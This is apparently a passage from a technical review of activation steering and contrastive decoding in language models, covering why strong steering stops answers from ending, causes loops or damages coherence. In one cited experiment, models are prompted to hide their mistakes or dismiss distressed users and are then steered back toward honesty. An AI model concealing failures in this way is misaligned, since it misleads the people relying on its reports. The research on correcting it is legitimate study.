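Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current state, t is the number of tokens so far, and ε is a small constant. Even when s is close to zero, the probability of ending the text can't fall below 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which approaches 1 as t grows. Choi and colleagues proved that text from this model always ends under greedy decoding, beam search, and top-k and top-p sampling.

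In practice, the gain depended on ε. An ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 20.72, and 27% of its greedy continuations had not ended after 1,000 tokens. With ε at 0.00001, perplexity was about the same (20.69), and this failure rate was 23%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. With ε at 0.0005, the failure rate fell to 7%, but perplexity rose to 21.63.

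The smaller value did so little because, under the formula, the minimum probability of ending rises slowly. With ε at 0.00001, it is only 1% after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach 50% until about 69,000. But if the software sampled from the full distribution, fewer than 1% of texts would get past 1,000 tokens with the same setting. The minimum applies at every token, even in the middle of a sentence, so the chances of continuing multiply.

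Neither paper tested steering, but the formula implies that a steering vector added to the model's activations can't push the probability of ending below the minimum, because that minimum depends only on the length of the text. A method that changes the probabilities after the model has produced them still could.

### What a small change in a logit does

The following examples are calculated, not measured. Suppose an unsteered model has a 0.2 probability of ending its answer at each sentence boundary. On average, it stops at the fifth boundary. If steering lowers the end token's logit by 3, the odds of ending at each boundary fall from 1:4 to about 1:80. The probability of ending is then about 0.012, and the model reaches about 81 boundaries on average, including the one where it stops.

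In general, if p is the original probability of ending and the logit falls by d, the expected number of boundaries is

1 + eᵈ (1 − p) / p

Steering can have a similar effect without changing the end token's logit. Suppose that at each sentence boundary the end token has a probability of 20%, the first word of a refusal has 10%, and all other tokens together have 70%. Raising the refusal word's logit by 3 increases its probability to about 69% and lowers the end token's to about 7%. The answer's expected length rises from 5 sentences to about 15, and most of the extra sentences would begin as refusals.

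Greedy decoding turns this gradual change into a sudden one. If the end token has 50% and the next most likely token 30%, the answer ends at the first boundary. Lowering the end token's logit by 1 makes the other token more likely, so the answer continues. If the probabilities are the same at every later boundary, the answer never ends.

When a method combines two models, a modest disagreement about stopping can be enough to keep the answer from ending. In SafeDecoding's formula at its standard strength of 3, the end token gets a value of −10% if the main model gives it 20% and the expert gives it 10%. SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, so this would matter only for a method that steered the whole answer. In the DExperts formula at a strength of 2, the odds of ending fall by a factor of 20 if the expert's odds are a little under a quarter of the anti-expert's.

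### When a filter removes the end token

A plausibility constraint can make it impossible for an answer to end. Suppose that at a sentence boundary the main model gives the first word of a repeated sentence a probability of 85% and the end token 8%. Contrastive decoding removes tokens below a tenth of the top probability, here 8.5%, so the end token is removed before the contrast can affect it. Without this filter, sampling from the main model would end the answer at about one such boundary in twelve.

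A list of tokens shared by two models can also leave out the end token. Suppose the main model ranks the end token second and the safety expert ranks it fiftieth. If the method extends both models' lists of top tokens only until they share five, it may stop at the tenth rank, before the end token appears on the expert's list. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* reduces this risk by returning to the main model's own list when that model's top choices are missing from the shared list.

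These examples also follow from the rules alone, but Choi and colleagues measured how much the choice of filter can matter in an unsteered model. With top-p sampling at p = 0.2, which often leaves only one candidate, their ordinary GPT-2 failed to end within 1,000 tokens in 25% of cases. With top-k sampling that always kept two candidates, the failure rate was zero to the precision reported, probably because the end token was the second choice often enough for the text to end.

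Adding the end token back after the filter, as Welleck and colleagues do, would make it possible for the answer to stop again. But their proof also requires the final probability of ending to be at least as high as the model's own. If a contrast then lowers the end token's score, that condition no longer holds, and the answer could still be very long.

### Why loops and failures to stop reinforce each other

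Each repetition in a loop makes another more likely, which lowers the probability of the end token and makes a filter more likely to discard it.

Longer answers are also more likely to enter a loop, because they give the model more chances to start one. Suppose that at each sentence boundary a model has a 20% chance of ending its answer and a 1% chance of starting a loop. About 5% of its answers would then enter a loop. Lowering the end token's logit by 3 would reduce the chance of ending to about 1%, so about half of all answers would enter a loop before they ended.

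Some loops also keep the model from reaching a point where it could plausibly end. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, a small reasoning model had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the error several times. Each attempt moved forward, but none produced an answer after which the model could stop.

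In samples from Welleck and colleagues, one continuation repeated "The One" until the cutoff, while their self-terminating model ended after a finite number of repetitions. These samples suggest that some repetitive text results from a failure to stop. Raising the probability of ending would shorten such text but leave the part before the ending just as repetitive.

### Models that end their answers differently

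Combining several models might also keep an answer from ending if the models would stop at different points. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combined expert versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, by adding their log-probabilities and subtracting the base model's. With one expert in mathematics and one in coding, the method worked well, solving 30.5% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 24.4% for the coding expert alone.

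When Kumar and colleagues added more experts, quality fell sharply. The combined model often continued with gibberish after what looked like a complete solution. They suggest that the experts disagreed about the end token, but did not test this or report how often it happened.

The explanation is plausible because the formula multiplies ratios. If two experts each give the end token twice the base model's probability and a third gives it a hundredth, the combined factor is 2 × 2 × 1/100, or 1/25. Each added expert could suppress the end token in this way. However, each one also makes the base model's weight more negative, which can promote absurd words, and that may have caused the gibberish instead.

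The models in that experiment used the same set of tokens. A mismatch could be worse between models that end their answers with different tokens, which can happen when one learned to continue documents and the other learned to take turns in a chat. Suppose each model gives its own end token a probability of 60%, the other's end token 0.01%, and the same continuing word nearly 40%. Each model alone would stop 60% of the time, but averaging their log-probabilities gives the two end tokens a combined probability of only about 4%.

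Averaging the plain probabilities gives each end token 30% and the continuing word 40%. Greedy decoding would therefore continue, even if the software accepted either token as an ending. That this happens in real systems is still a hypothesis. A direct test would be to run the same pair of models with and without a step that merges their end tokens into one, then compare how many answers reach the length limit.

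### Steering how much longer an answer will be

Activation steering can change the probability of stopping too. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this in reasoning models, which write a special marker to end their reasoning before they give the final answer. They built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations for hard and easy mathematics problems. Adding the vector lowered the marker's logit, and the reasoning got longer. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

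The vector had far less effect on the token that ends the whole text, and the final answers stayed about the same length. Because a vector can delay one kind of stopping while barely changing another, the total token count may not show which kind it affected.

In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain an estimate of how many tokens remain. They trained linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the activations, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The texts ranged from counting exercises to trivia and mathematics, and included only answers that had ended naturally.

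On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by an average of 37 tokens when estimating the remaining length, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Estimating the length once, at the end of the prompt, and then counting down gave an error of 44, so the activations gained information about length during the answer. Probes trained on shuffled lengths did little better than guessing the median.

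Probes trained on ordinary language often worked on other datasets too, beating the constant guess in 29 of 44 tests, while probes trained on counting exercises did so in only 2 of 28. In the smaller model Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction. The test could not rule out that the probe had simply learned to react to that word.

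Merzouk and colleagues turned the probe's weights into a steering vector to test whether the direction could also change answer length. They added the vector to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at every token while the model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A positive strength should make answers longer and a negative one shorter. The table shows some of the results, with the paper's average log-likelihoods converted to perplexity under the unsteered model.

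| Layer | Strength | Mean length in tokens | Answers that reached the limit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 227–232 | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| 8 | −8 | 21.7 | 0.0% | 29 |
| 8 | +4 | 201.9 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 8 | +12 | 1,024.0 | 100.0% | 1.3 |
| 16 | −12 | 318.4 | 25.3% | 29 |
| 16 | +4 | 798.4 | 67.1% | 1.3 |
| 16 | +8 | 1,023.4 | 99.9% | 1.3 |
| 24 | −8 | 155.3 | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| 24 | +8 | 282.9 | 2.1% | 1.3 |

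At layer 24, the vector worked as intended at strengths from −8 to +8. Answers got steadily longer as the strength rose, and few reached the length limit. The researchers chose that layer and range after seeing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation elsewhere.

The effect was much less orderly at the earlier layers. At layer 16, 67.1% of answers reached the length limit at a strength of +4. At layer 8, the same strength made answers slightly shorter, while a strength of −8 cut the mean length to 21.7 tokens. Those short answers had a perplexity of about 29, which suggests they were broken rather than concise.

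Steering at layer 16 with a strength of −12 should have shortened answers, but it made a quarter of them reach the limit. So strong steering can also keep an answer from ending by damaging the text, whatever the vector represents. Merzouk and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same size, which would have helped to separate this damage from the effect of what the vector represents. They also didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct.

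In settings where at least 99.9% of answers reached the length limit, perplexity was only about 1.3, close to the unsteered 1.2. Low perplexity is typical of loops, but predictable, unnecessary extra working could produce similar values, and a long exact loop might well have scored below the unsteered text. The researchers call these settings "degenerate", but they use that word for any setting where answers run to the limit or become improbable, and they don't say that the answers loop. Counting repeated phrases would show whether they loop.

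Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, did check for loops, using the same model and the same problems. They steered the model away from the activations that normally come just before its final answer. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of answers looped, and the added length was real extra reasoning. Above about 0.8, the model repeated the content of its steps without making progress. Their vector was based on the marker that introduces the final answer, not the end-of-sequence token, but the result shows that delaying a conclusion can lengthen reasoning at low strengths and cause repetition at higher ones.

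None of the three experiments steered toward safety, and the vector in Merzouk and colleagues' experiment encodes length. A safety vector could still affect length. Researchers often build one from the difference between refusals and compliant answers, and refusals are usually shorter, so the vector may contain some of the direction that controls length. That would tend to make answers end sooner, at least at moderate strengths. Comparing the probability of the end token at sentence boundaries with and without the safety vector would test this.

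## How a constant push on activations becomes repeated words

Recent theory predicts how token probabilities change as activation steering gets stronger. Its predictions are clearest when steering is very weak or very strong, but repeated phrases probably arise at strengths in between.

### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors are the difference between two average activations. To steer a model toward safe code, for example, researchers could run safe and malicious coding prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average each set separately. Subtracting the malicious average from the safe average gives the steering vector v. Features that both sets share, such as English grammar, largely cancel out.

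While the model writes, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for the safe prompts and (3, 2) for the malicious ones. The vector would be (2, 0), so a strength of 3 would add 6 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

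This basic method adds the same vector at every token, so a vector that makes an apology more likely keeps doing so after the model has apologised.

### Why most words become more likely and then less

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how this push changes next-token probabilities in a model simple enough for exact proofs. Each word in the model's vocabulary belongs to one concept, and all concepts have the same number of words. Each prompt contains words from only one concept. A word's probability depends only on whether the prompt is about that word's concept, and is higher when it is.

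The simplified model has no layers. It stores one vector for each prompt, converts that vector into logits, and perfectly reproduces the probabilities in its training data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts can mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

In this model, steering changes each token's probability as follows:

p_steered(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(α M(token))

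The score M is the token's average log-probability after prompts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting prompts. The formula has the same form as the one in DExperts, but uses two sets of prompts instead of an expert and an anti-expert model. In this simple case, pushing on activations is therefore the same operation as contrasting probabilities.

The table applies the formula to four words with invented scores and starting probabilities.

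| Word | Score | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 3 | 1% | 13% | 42% | 69% | 94% |
| "careful" | 2 | 9% | 44% | 52% | 31% | 6% |
| "the" | 0 | 50% | 33% | 5% | 0.4% | <0.1% |
| "Sure" | −1 | 40% | 10% | 0.6% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

"Sorry" keeps rising, while "careful" peaks at about 55% near a strength of 1.6 and then falls. Even "the" rises slightly at first, to 51% at a strength of 0.2, because it gains as "Sure" declines.

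The words rise and fall because they compete for a fixed total. As the strength increases, each token's probability changes at the rate

p(token) × (M(token) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token gains while its score is above the average and loses once its score is below it. Steering moves probability toward high-scoring tokens, so the average keeps rising and eventually passes every score except the highest. The token with the highest score therefore never stops gaining, and the one with the lowest score never gains at all.

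Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than those of tokens within it, and that the concept's total probability always rises with strength, along an S-shaped curve. If "sorry" and "careful" make up the target concept, their combined share in the table rises from 10% to 57%, then 94%, then over 99%. A measure of how often the model expresses the concept would improve at every step, even though almost the only change between strengths of 3 and 5 is that one word replaces the other.

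The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts that included evil, joy, lying and sycophancy. For most vectors, they averaged over 500 texts about the concept and 500 texts that the model had written from an empty prompt. When they steered middle or late layers, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Steering early layers gave less regular results.

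The theory was worse at predicting which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens had the highest scores when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered a middle one.

### Why a small push costs little

The same paper shows how steering affects cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text and is the logarithm of perplexity. For small strengths,

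extra cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × variance of M

where the variance is an average over prompts. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the extra error. For the four words above, the increase is about 0.004 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.018 at 0.2. At a strength of 1, it is 0.60.

The formula has no term proportional to α because the simplified model already fits its training data as well as possible. A small change to the model in either direction therefore barely affects the fit.

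In real models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted U shape around zero. But higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean worse writing. A model steered to refuse more often should predict ordinary web text less well, even if its refusals are perfectly written.

### What remains at very high strength

Real models also normalise their activations, rescaling each one to a standard size, which changes what happens when the push is very strong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a limit for the standard transformer design, provided the software adds a non-zero vector at every position.

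At the last layer, the steered activation is the sum of the original activation h, the push αv, and the later layers' outputs. Each later layer normalises its input, so its output stays within a fixed limit however strong the push. As α grows, the push becomes much larger than the rest of the sum. The model then normalises the sum before computing the logits, which removes the size of the push and leaves only its direction.

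A two-number example shows the effect, leaving out the later layers. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), and the steering vector is (1, 0). Adding the vector at a strength of 1 and rescaling each sum to a length of 1 gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.20, 0.98), which are still very different. At a strength of 100, the results are (0.999, 0.04) and (0.999, 0.05), so the model would treat the two prompts almost identically.

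In the limit of a very strong push, the logits depend only on the steering vector and the model's fixed output weights, so the question and the words written so far have no effect. Making the push even stronger changes nothing, which is why cross-entropy levels off at high strengths. Normalisation keeps the logits finite, so several tokens can keep a substantial probability, whereas in the simplified model the highest-scoring token would get all the probability unless another tied with it.

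### What the limit implies for a whole answer

The theorem is about a single next-token distribution. Its consequences for a whole answer are inferences, and they assume that the software also steers the tokens the model has just written.

Greedy decoding would choose the same token at every step until it reached the length limit. If that token were the end-of-sequence token, the answer would be empty.

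Sampling would be like drawing words from a bag and putting each one back. If the bag held ten equally likely words, the model would repeat the previous word about 10% of the time, and the text would be those ten words in random order. In 200 words of such text, about 99% of the four-word runs would be different, so counting repeated runs would not reveal the problem.

The chance of stopping would also be the same at every step, whether or not the text had reached a sensible end. If the end token had a probability of 5%, the average answer would be about 20 tokens long. At 0.1%, the average would be about 1,000 tokens, and 36% of answers would reach a limit of 1,024. Top-k or top-p sampling might exclude the end token, and because the distribution never changes, it would then exclude it at every step.

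Very strong steering could therefore make answers extremely short or endless. Merzouk and colleagues saw both when they steered an early layer to change answer length, although they didn't test whether the output still depended on the prompt.

The words in the bag are usually related to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded the ten most likely next tokens at a strength of 200, and the table lists some of the complete words among them.

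| Concept | Some of the most likely next words |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, laughter, joyful |
| Evil | terror, deadly, murderous |
| Lying | truth, absurd, thieves |
| Sycophancy | brilliant, impeccable, superior |
| Depression | sadness, despair, discomfort |
| Apathy | okay, whatnot, probably |
| Impoliteness | stupid, insulting, rude |
| Optimism | cheerful, someday, cherish |
| Humour | hilarious, silly, comedic |
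| Mathematics | geometric, algebra, infinite |
| Coding | software, robot, digital |
| Medicine | clinical, patients, neurological |

The list for lying includes "truth", so a vector can promote words associated with a concept even when they mean the opposite. Refusal was not one of the 12 concepts, but if a refusal vector behaved the same way, sampling might produce "sorry", "cannot" and "unable" in no particular order rather than a proper refusal.

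For some layers and concepts, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of steering strengths, and the output degenerated. In these cases, the share of outputs that expressed the concept did not follow the predicted S shape.

The automated judge caused other departures from the curve. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak. Stricter instructions for the judge removed most of that peak.

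### Loops at moderate strength

In the limit of strong steering, the text no longer affects which token comes next, so greedy decoding can only repeat a single token. To repeat a phrase such as "I can't help with that", the model must still choose each token based on the words before it. Repeated phrases are therefore a sign that the steering is below that limit.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) give examples of such loops in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward positive sentiment, using a vector 1.2 times as long as the average activation. After "as a young child," the model wrote "I was a very good student" three times before the sample ended. When they used a different kind of vector to steer toward terms about scientific testing, the model kept repeating "the determination of the method for."

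At these strengths, the constant push and the model's own tendency to copy may reinforce each other. In an invented example, an unsteered model has a 2% chance of writing a stock apology at a sentence boundary, which rises to 10% after one copy and 30% after two. If steering multiplies the odds by 20 each time, these chances become 29%, 69% and 90%. The push is the same at every boundary, but it turns a slight tendency to repeat into a strong one. None of the experiments measured the two effects separately.

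### Alignment gains and lost helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived two bounds that together favour moderate steering. They score a model's behaviour from −1, when every answer is misaligned, to +1, when every answer is aligned. If the change at the last layer separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, then the score is at least

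tanh(kα + c)

The constant c comes from the model's score without steering, and k depends on the model and on how cleanly the push separates the two kinds of answer. If the unsteered score is −0.5 and k is 1, the bound rises to 0.42 at a strength of 1, 0.90 at 2 and 0.99 at 3. It climbs almost in a straight line at first and then levels off. A model that starts very close to −1 needs a stronger push before its score climbs quickly.

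The other bound concerns helpfulness, which the researchers define as the probability of answering a question correctly. They assume that when a question is unrelated to the behaviour, steering adds random noise to the logits of the most likely tokens. Small random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the steering strength. Halving a small strength therefore halves the gain in alignment but cuts the loss of helpfulness to about a quarter.

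Wolf and colleagues tested this on two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat model toward them. In every case, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the behaviour score from negative to positive. At that strength, the probability of answering multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly had not fallen far, and the decline roughly followed the predicted curve.

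The constants were less accurate than the shapes of the curves. Fitting the alignment curves gave k between 0.5 and 3, while a separate estimate from the model's last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4.

The bound on behaviour implies that strong enough steering will produce aligned answers, if the assumptions hold. But the test for harmful behaviour only checks whether an answer carries out a dangerous request, so a string of random words would presumably count as aligned. The bound is therefore compatible with the breakdown that Taimeskhanov and colleagues later predicted for very strong steering.

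The helpfulness test has a similar limitation, since choosing A, B, C or D takes one token and can't reveal a loop. The researchers also tested longer answers by asking the models to write code. Performance was again best near zero strength and dropped on either side.

According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic found similar trends in alignment and helpfulness in a 2024 study that steered a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to reduce social bias.

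### Leaving the states seen in training

A popular explanation for the damage is that a strong steering push can create activations unlike any the later layers processed during training, when all activations came from real text. These layers may then respond badly. Researchers often call the region of natural activations a manifold and describe steered activations as "off-manifold".

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical account on this idea. They prepared pairs of answers, one that showed a trait and one that showed its opposite, and measured the probability of each in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They defined preference as how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, and utility as the total probability of the two answers, which falls when the model becomes more likely to write something else.

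As the strength increased, preference rose in nearly a straight line, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Changing some of the model's weights instead of adding a vector produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors.

Xu and colleagues fitted these results with curves that assume the model works less well as activations move away from the manifold. R² was above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the formulas have eight or nine adjustable numbers, and the researchers assumed the distance from the manifold instead of measuring it. Other explanations might fit just as well.

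Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether unnatural activations cause the damage. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from web text until it could generate realistic new ones. They then added noise to each steered activation and used the diffusion model to remove the noise. This moves the activation toward natural ones while keeping much of its meaning. If unnatural activations are the cause, the correction should make the text more fluent without erasing the concept.

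That is largely what happened. When the researchers steered a Llama chat model toward an "evil" persona, fluency fell to 34 out of 100 at a strength of 2.0. With the correction, it didn't fall that low until a strength of 3.0, and the persona was stronger. The correction also improved the trade-off for two other personality traits, for positive and negative sentiment, and across 500 other steering directions.

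The corrected text expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. Weaker steering would have produced more fluent text that expressed the concept less, so the correction must have done more than cancel part of the push.

In the sentiment tests, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Vectors that long should push activations furthest from natural ones. The correction also worked better when the diffusion model was trained with more compute and could imitate natural activations more closely. Both findings support the explanation.

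The examples suggest that the correction can remove loops. After "as a young child," the corrected model generated a sentence about always having been fascinated by the story of a little girl. In another example, the uncorrected text described a government plan to build "a new 1,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros, while the corrected text described a railway line 1,000 km long. Both settings had the same average fluency score, equivalent to a perplexity of about 13, so comparing only the scores would have missed the difference.

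However, these are selected examples, and the researchers didn't report how often the text looped. Their method also adds randomness at every token, which might break loops even if it didn't make the activations more natural. Adding similar randomness without moving the activations toward natural ones would help separate the two effects.

Pletenev's experiments with random vectors also fit the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, a random push raised perplexity far more than a larger push toward formal language, perhaps because some directions move activations out of the natural region sooner. But the explanation doesn't account for why the Llama model degraded so much less.

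### How coherence falls as strength increases

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how answer quality changes with steering strength across 50 behaviours, including formatting habits, personality traits, deception and impersonations of famous people. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples and added it to the activations at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

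Traits were most visible at low to moderate steering strengths and faded at higher ones. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked a model to adopt the behaviour. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted.

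These averages may include strengths that were clearly too high, so they don't show how coherent the text was at the best setting. Bas and Novak report that steered answers were more often repetitive or unrelated to what came before, but give no count.

The finding that traits rise and then fall seems to conflict with the proof that a concept's total probability always rises. Different judging rules could explain much of this conflict. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a judge that accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak rated how well the answer showed each trait, using a separate scoring guide for each one. A string of cheerful words would pass the first test but might score poorly on the second.

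The safe range also depended on the behaviour. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked earlier than simple styles and stock characters, and impersonations of famous people lost quality early. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045), although the researchers had expected a larger gap to produce better steering.

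Vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before text quality collapsed. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector. Averaging more examples may also make the vector shorter, so the same strength would push the activations less. Expressing each strength as a fraction of the activation's length, as Pletenev does, would show which explanation is right.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) amplified and suppressed six traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Coherence fell in both directions, but it collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait. They link this to extreme personas being far from what the models normally write, which agrees with the off-manifold explanation.

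The finding is encouraging for safety steering that suppresses an undesirable trait. Steering toward refusal could be riskier because refusing everything is also far from a model's normal behavior, but the experiment didn't test this.

Much of the damage didn't show up in standard test scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at steering strengths where coherence had already collapsed. Instruction-following scores fell only slightly, and later than coherence did. Perplexity didn't reliably track coherence either.

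Other researchers did find that MMLU scores fell as steering got stronger, including Wolf and colleagues with Llama 2 and Taimeskhanov and colleagues with a vector for evil. The models and ranges of steering strength differed between studies, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But a stable MMLU score doesn't show that a model can still write coherently.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is where the software adds the vector. It usually adds it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The stream carries information about facts, places and much else, so changing it can disturb features unrelated to the trait. In each model, they found three attention heads in a single layer that strongly influenced persona and style. Steering only those heads changed the model's persona with much less loss of coherence.

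Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the steering strength in two steps. Researchers would first rule out strengths that concentrate probability on a few tokens or make the output independent of the prompt. From the rest, they would choose the strength that makes the output express the concept most while keeping a measure of quality, such as cross-entropy, within a set limit.

Cross-entropy alone could miss loops, though. It measures how well the model predicts text that people have written, so the model never continues from its own repeated phrases.

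## What happens when only some tokens are steered

Standard activation steering adds the same vector at every token, even when the text already shows the desired behaviour. Selective steering adds the vector at only some tokens, or varies its strength from token to token, so it can help test what causes repetition. If the same vector causes less repetition when added at fewer tokens, constant application is part of the problem.

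In the earlier example of a stock apology, constant steering raised the chance of a first copy from 2% to 29%, a second from 10% to 69%, and a third from 30% to 90%, so the chance of three in a row was about 18%. If the software stopped steering after the first apology, the chance of that first apology would still be 29%, but the chance of three in a row would fall to about 0.9%. Steering at a random half of the boundaries would lower the chance of three in a row to 3.7%, but would also cut the chance of the first apology to about 15%.

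However, selective steering usually pushes less in total, which could reduce repetition even if the timing made no difference. It may also change the model's behaviour less. An ideal test would compare selective steering with steering every token, at the same total push and the same resulting behaviour, and count the loops in each. Each available experiment does only part of this.

### Steering only the tokens that look misaligned

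*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares uniform steering with two selective methods. The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in system prompts to hide their mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

A classifier trained to separate the activations of aligned and misaligned answers is used to decide which tokens to steer. It provides a direction and a boundary. A token's projection is its position along that direction, and the token counts as misaligned if its projection is below the boundary.

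The target method moves every token below the boundary to one fixed point on the aligned side. The mirror method moves each of these tokens by

2α(m − ρ)

where m is the boundary, ρ is the token's projection and α is the steering strength. At a strength of 1, a token ends up as far above the boundary as it started below it. Both methods leave tokens above the boundary alone.

The table applies each method to invented projections, using the strengths that the researchers chose for compassion on Llama. The boundary is at 0, misaligned answers average −3, and aligned answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

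| Starting projection | Uniform, strength 2 | Target, strength 24 | Mirror, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| −1 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Uniform steering pushes even tokens that are already well aligned. The mirror method pushes the least aligned token hardest, so a selective method may still push hard on the tokens it steers.

### Repetition over a conversation

The researchers tested all three methods in conversations between two copies of the same model. The steered copy, which had the malicious prompt, played the assistant, and the unsteered copy played the user. The honesty test had 20 five-turn conversations in which the user asked about a failure the assistant had been told to conceal. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user.

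Two measures tracked repetition across turns. Sentence reuse is the share of sentences that match one from an earlier turn with a similarity score above 0.8. Cross-turn repetition is the share of a turn's distinct four-word sequences that already appeared in earlier turns. Both tend to rise even without steering, because a longer conversation contains more text to match.

On Llama, uniform steering produced the most repetition by both measures, the target method less, and the mirror method the least. In the honesty test, the mirror method stayed close to the level of an unsteered model with an honest prompt.

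The share of repeated four-word runs within a single answer is a closer measure of looping than repetition across turns, since a model can repeat a reassurance in a later turn without degenerating. Under uniform compassion steering, this share rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. It rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. In the shorter honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% with every method. These figures are averages, so a few answers could still have been mostly loops.

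A weaker steering effect doesn't easily explain the target method's advantage. In single-answer tests at the same settings, the target method scored 77 out of 100 for honesty and 75 for compassion, while uniform steering scored 75 and 78. The mirror method scored 62 and 71, so a weaker effect could explain some of its lower repetition.

However, uniform steering moved activations about three times as far in total along the honesty direction as the selective methods did, and orders of magnitude further along the compassion direction. The conversations had no control in which uniform steering was weak enough to match the selective methods' total movement.

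The honesty results also suggest that moving tokens to a fixed point, instead of adding the same amount to each, may reduce repetition even when the target method skips few tokens. On Llama, neutral text often falls below the honesty boundary, so the target method steers it too. This lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 82.2% to 65.8%, a larger loss than uniform steering caused. But the target method produced less repetition in conversation than uniform steering did.

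In one set of single-answer results on Llama, the software steered only the answer, not the prompt, and all three methods scored 62 for compassion. Coherence was 93 with uniform steering and 94 with each selective method. At that moderate level of compassion, selective steering made almost no difference to the coherence of a single answer.

The gap was much larger in a toxicity test. All three methods largely restored polite behaviour on Llama, with scores of 79 to 85. But at the strength uniform steering needed for this, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary instructions over the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. For the selective methods, the figure stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. The test didn't measure repetition, so it isn't clear what made the answers worse.

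### Longer answers on one model but not the other

Uniform compassion steering also lengthened Llama's answers. At strengths of 4 and above (the conversations used 2), the average length rose from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024. If the answers that ended naturally still averaged 360 tokens, about 96% of all answers must have reached the limit.

With the selective methods, answers were no longer than those of an unsteered model given a compassionate prompt. Honesty steering barely changed answer length with any method.

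Uniform steering didn't lengthen Qwen's answers, but it did make them incoherent at high strengths. This fits the theory, which allows both very short and endless answers in the high-strength limit.

### Choosing tokens at random or by need

Random gating, the simplest selective method, steers each token with a fixed probability, whatever the model has written. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested this method for reducing toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity.

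Random gating can't identify the tokens that need steering, so this result may only show that full steering was stronger than necessary. In the same paper, the best strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, which suggests that the total amount of steering matters.

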